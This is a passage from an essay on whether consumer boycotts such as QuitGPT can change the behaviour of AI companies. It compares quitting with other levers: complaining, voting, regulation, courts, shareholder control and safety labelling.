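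*A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) reports that QuitGPT was still active in June. A broader campaign, Resist and Unsubscribe, asked people in February to cancel subscriptions from Amazon and other large technology companies. The campaign repeats QuitGPT's advice that the most effective boycotts were narrow and easy. That fits the evidence from Bud Light, and cancelling one chatbot is easier than giving up AI.

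### AI inside other companies

People can delete ChatGPT, but they can't avoid the AI inside the search engines, email, maps and banks they use, as Stacker's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026) points out. Even if they knew which company supplied that AI, they would have little influence over the company.

Suppose a bank earns $300 a year from each customer and spends $2 of it on an AI model that screens loan applications. A customer who leaves in protest costs the bank $300 and the AI company $2 at most. If she moves to another bank that uses the same model, the AI company loses nothing. Enough complaints might persuade the bank to change its supplier, and the AI company would then lose the whole contract. But the customers would have to find out which model the bank uses and object to the same thing, and the bank would need an acceptable alternative.

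In an AI-run economy, this problem would affect almost every purchase. A loaf of bread might depend on AI systems that managed the farm, the mill, the lorries and the power station. A shopper who objected to one of those systems would have to trace it through all those firms to avoid it, and she could not stop buying food altogether.

TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?* (2026) reports a polling executive's complaint that people who say they oppose AI use it anyway. They may not be hypocrites, since someone who gives up ChatGPT because she opposes a data centre near her home loses a useful tool, and the data centre still opens. The students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok were in a similar position.

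### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman compared two ways people can respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. People who leave cost the organisation money, but it learns what to fix from those who complain.

Hirschman did not think more exit was always better. He had been puzzled that Nigeria's state railway kept performing badly even though lorries were taking its customers. Competition had made the railway less likely to improve, because the customers who cared most about good service had left and no longer put pressure on it, and the government covered its losses.

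Investors could cover an AI company's losses when customers leave, as Nigeria's treasury did for the state railway. If the users most worried about surveillance all leave ChatGPT, OpenAI will also get fewer complaints about surveillance from its remaining users.

He also warned that rival firms can keep exchanging dissatisfied customers without any of them improving. If every AI company cut its safety tests, each would lose some angry users and gain some of its rivals'. Their revenue would stay the same, and people would keep looking for a safer product that nobody sold. Customers can reward a company for refusing a contract by switching from ChatGPT to Claude, but they can't use that switch to object to any company building more powerful AI, since both companies are trying to.

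### Dollars and ballots

The economist James Buchanan compared buying with voting in *Individual Choice in Voting and the Market* (1954). A shopper who pays for bread knows she will get it whatever other people buy, whereas a voter can't be sure her choice will win. But Buchanan thought voters were more likely than shoppers to consider the whole community, because they know they are choosing for it. He also noted that each voter has one vote, while shoppers have very unequal amounts of money.

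Markets can also reflect how much people care. Suppose an independent safety inspection adds $3 a month to the cost of a chatbot. Of 100 users, 30 would pay $10 a month for the inspection and 70 would pay only $1. The 30 would lose a vote on whether to require inspections, but in a market they can buy an inspected chatbot while the others buy a cheaper one. Users can also switch chatbots the next month instead of waiting years for an election.

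Paying for inspection works if it protects only the person who pays, for example by keeping her messages private. But if a chatbot might help someone attack the power grid, inspecting 30 of them isn't enough, because the 70 uninspected ones would still be in use. As with the flood wall, the 30 can't buy protection for themselves alone. They have to persuade at least 21 others to vote for a rule that covers everyone.

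Even where a market works, people with little money can't show through their spending how much they care about safety, and a government could reduce the spending power of people who live on transfers.

### Regulators, courts and shareholders

Unlike shoppers, a regulator with the right powers can examine an AI company's test results before a product goes on sale, say exactly what is wrong with it, and keep it off the market. But a regulator needs a law, expert staff and politicians who support it, and the companies it regulates will lobby over all three. According to the university's summary of the store-visits study, regulators, shareholders and suppliers may have much more power than shoppers to change a company.

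Courts can force a company to hand over internal documents, so they can uncover conduct that customers never see. They also explain in their judgments what the company did wrong. But they usually act after the harm has happened, sometimes many years later. People had complained about addictive social media long before the 2026 ruling against Meta and Google, and most users kept using the apps in the meantime.

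Unlike customers, shareholders can often replace the people in charge of a company. But buying Anthropic shares gives the public very little power. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) explains that a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so all the other shareholders together couldn't outvote the founders. A trust whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic has the right to choose most of the board.

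The trust could in principle act on a safety problem without waiting for sales to fall. Mowshowitz is sceptical because he thinks the founders and employees together can overrule it, and that it looks more like an ordinary governance body than one specialising in AI safety.

### The case for spending

Unlike everyone else, customers don't need permission to act. A subscriber can cancel tonight without winning an election, hiring a lawyer or buying a share. This matters most for people outside the United States. They make up most of ChatGPT's users, since it has over three times as many weekly users as the country has people, and they can stop using it even though most of them can't vote for the government with the most power over OpenAI.

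Customers can also reward good conduct if they can recognise it, and some will pay extra to do so, though many won't pay much. In a 2015 study, the political scientist Jens Hainmueller and colleagues put Fair Trade labels on coffee in 26 American supermarkets. Sales were almost 10% higher than when the same coffee had a generic label. When the researchers raised the price of the cheaper labelled coffee by 9%, its sales fell by 30%, but sales of a more expensive labelled coffee held steady after a similar increase.

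A trustworthy safety label for AI might work in a similar way. Businesses could make better use of it than consumers, because they buy more and employ people who can check the evidence. A bank could refuse to buy any model that an outside auditor hadn't tested. If several large banks did so, AI companies would have a strong reason to pay for audits, and the banks' customers would benefit without knowing anything about AI. But the banks would probably insist only on tests for dangers that could cost them money.

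A boycott can also lead people more powerful than customers to act. McDonnell and colleagues found that after a boycott, politicians returned a larger share of the company's campaign donations, and the company received fewer invitations to appear before Congress and won fewer government contracts. An AI company that hopes to sell to the government could lose far more this way than from cancelled subscriptions.

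The size of these effects depended partly on how much media attention the boycott received, so coverage matters as well as cancellations for campaigners who want officials to act. King found that boycotts backed by a large organisation got more than ten times as much follow-up coverage as those by informal groups, and boycotts with a public demonstration got about twice as much as similar ones without. QuitGPT organised a protest outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, which may have put more pressure on the company than another thousand people quietly deleting the app.
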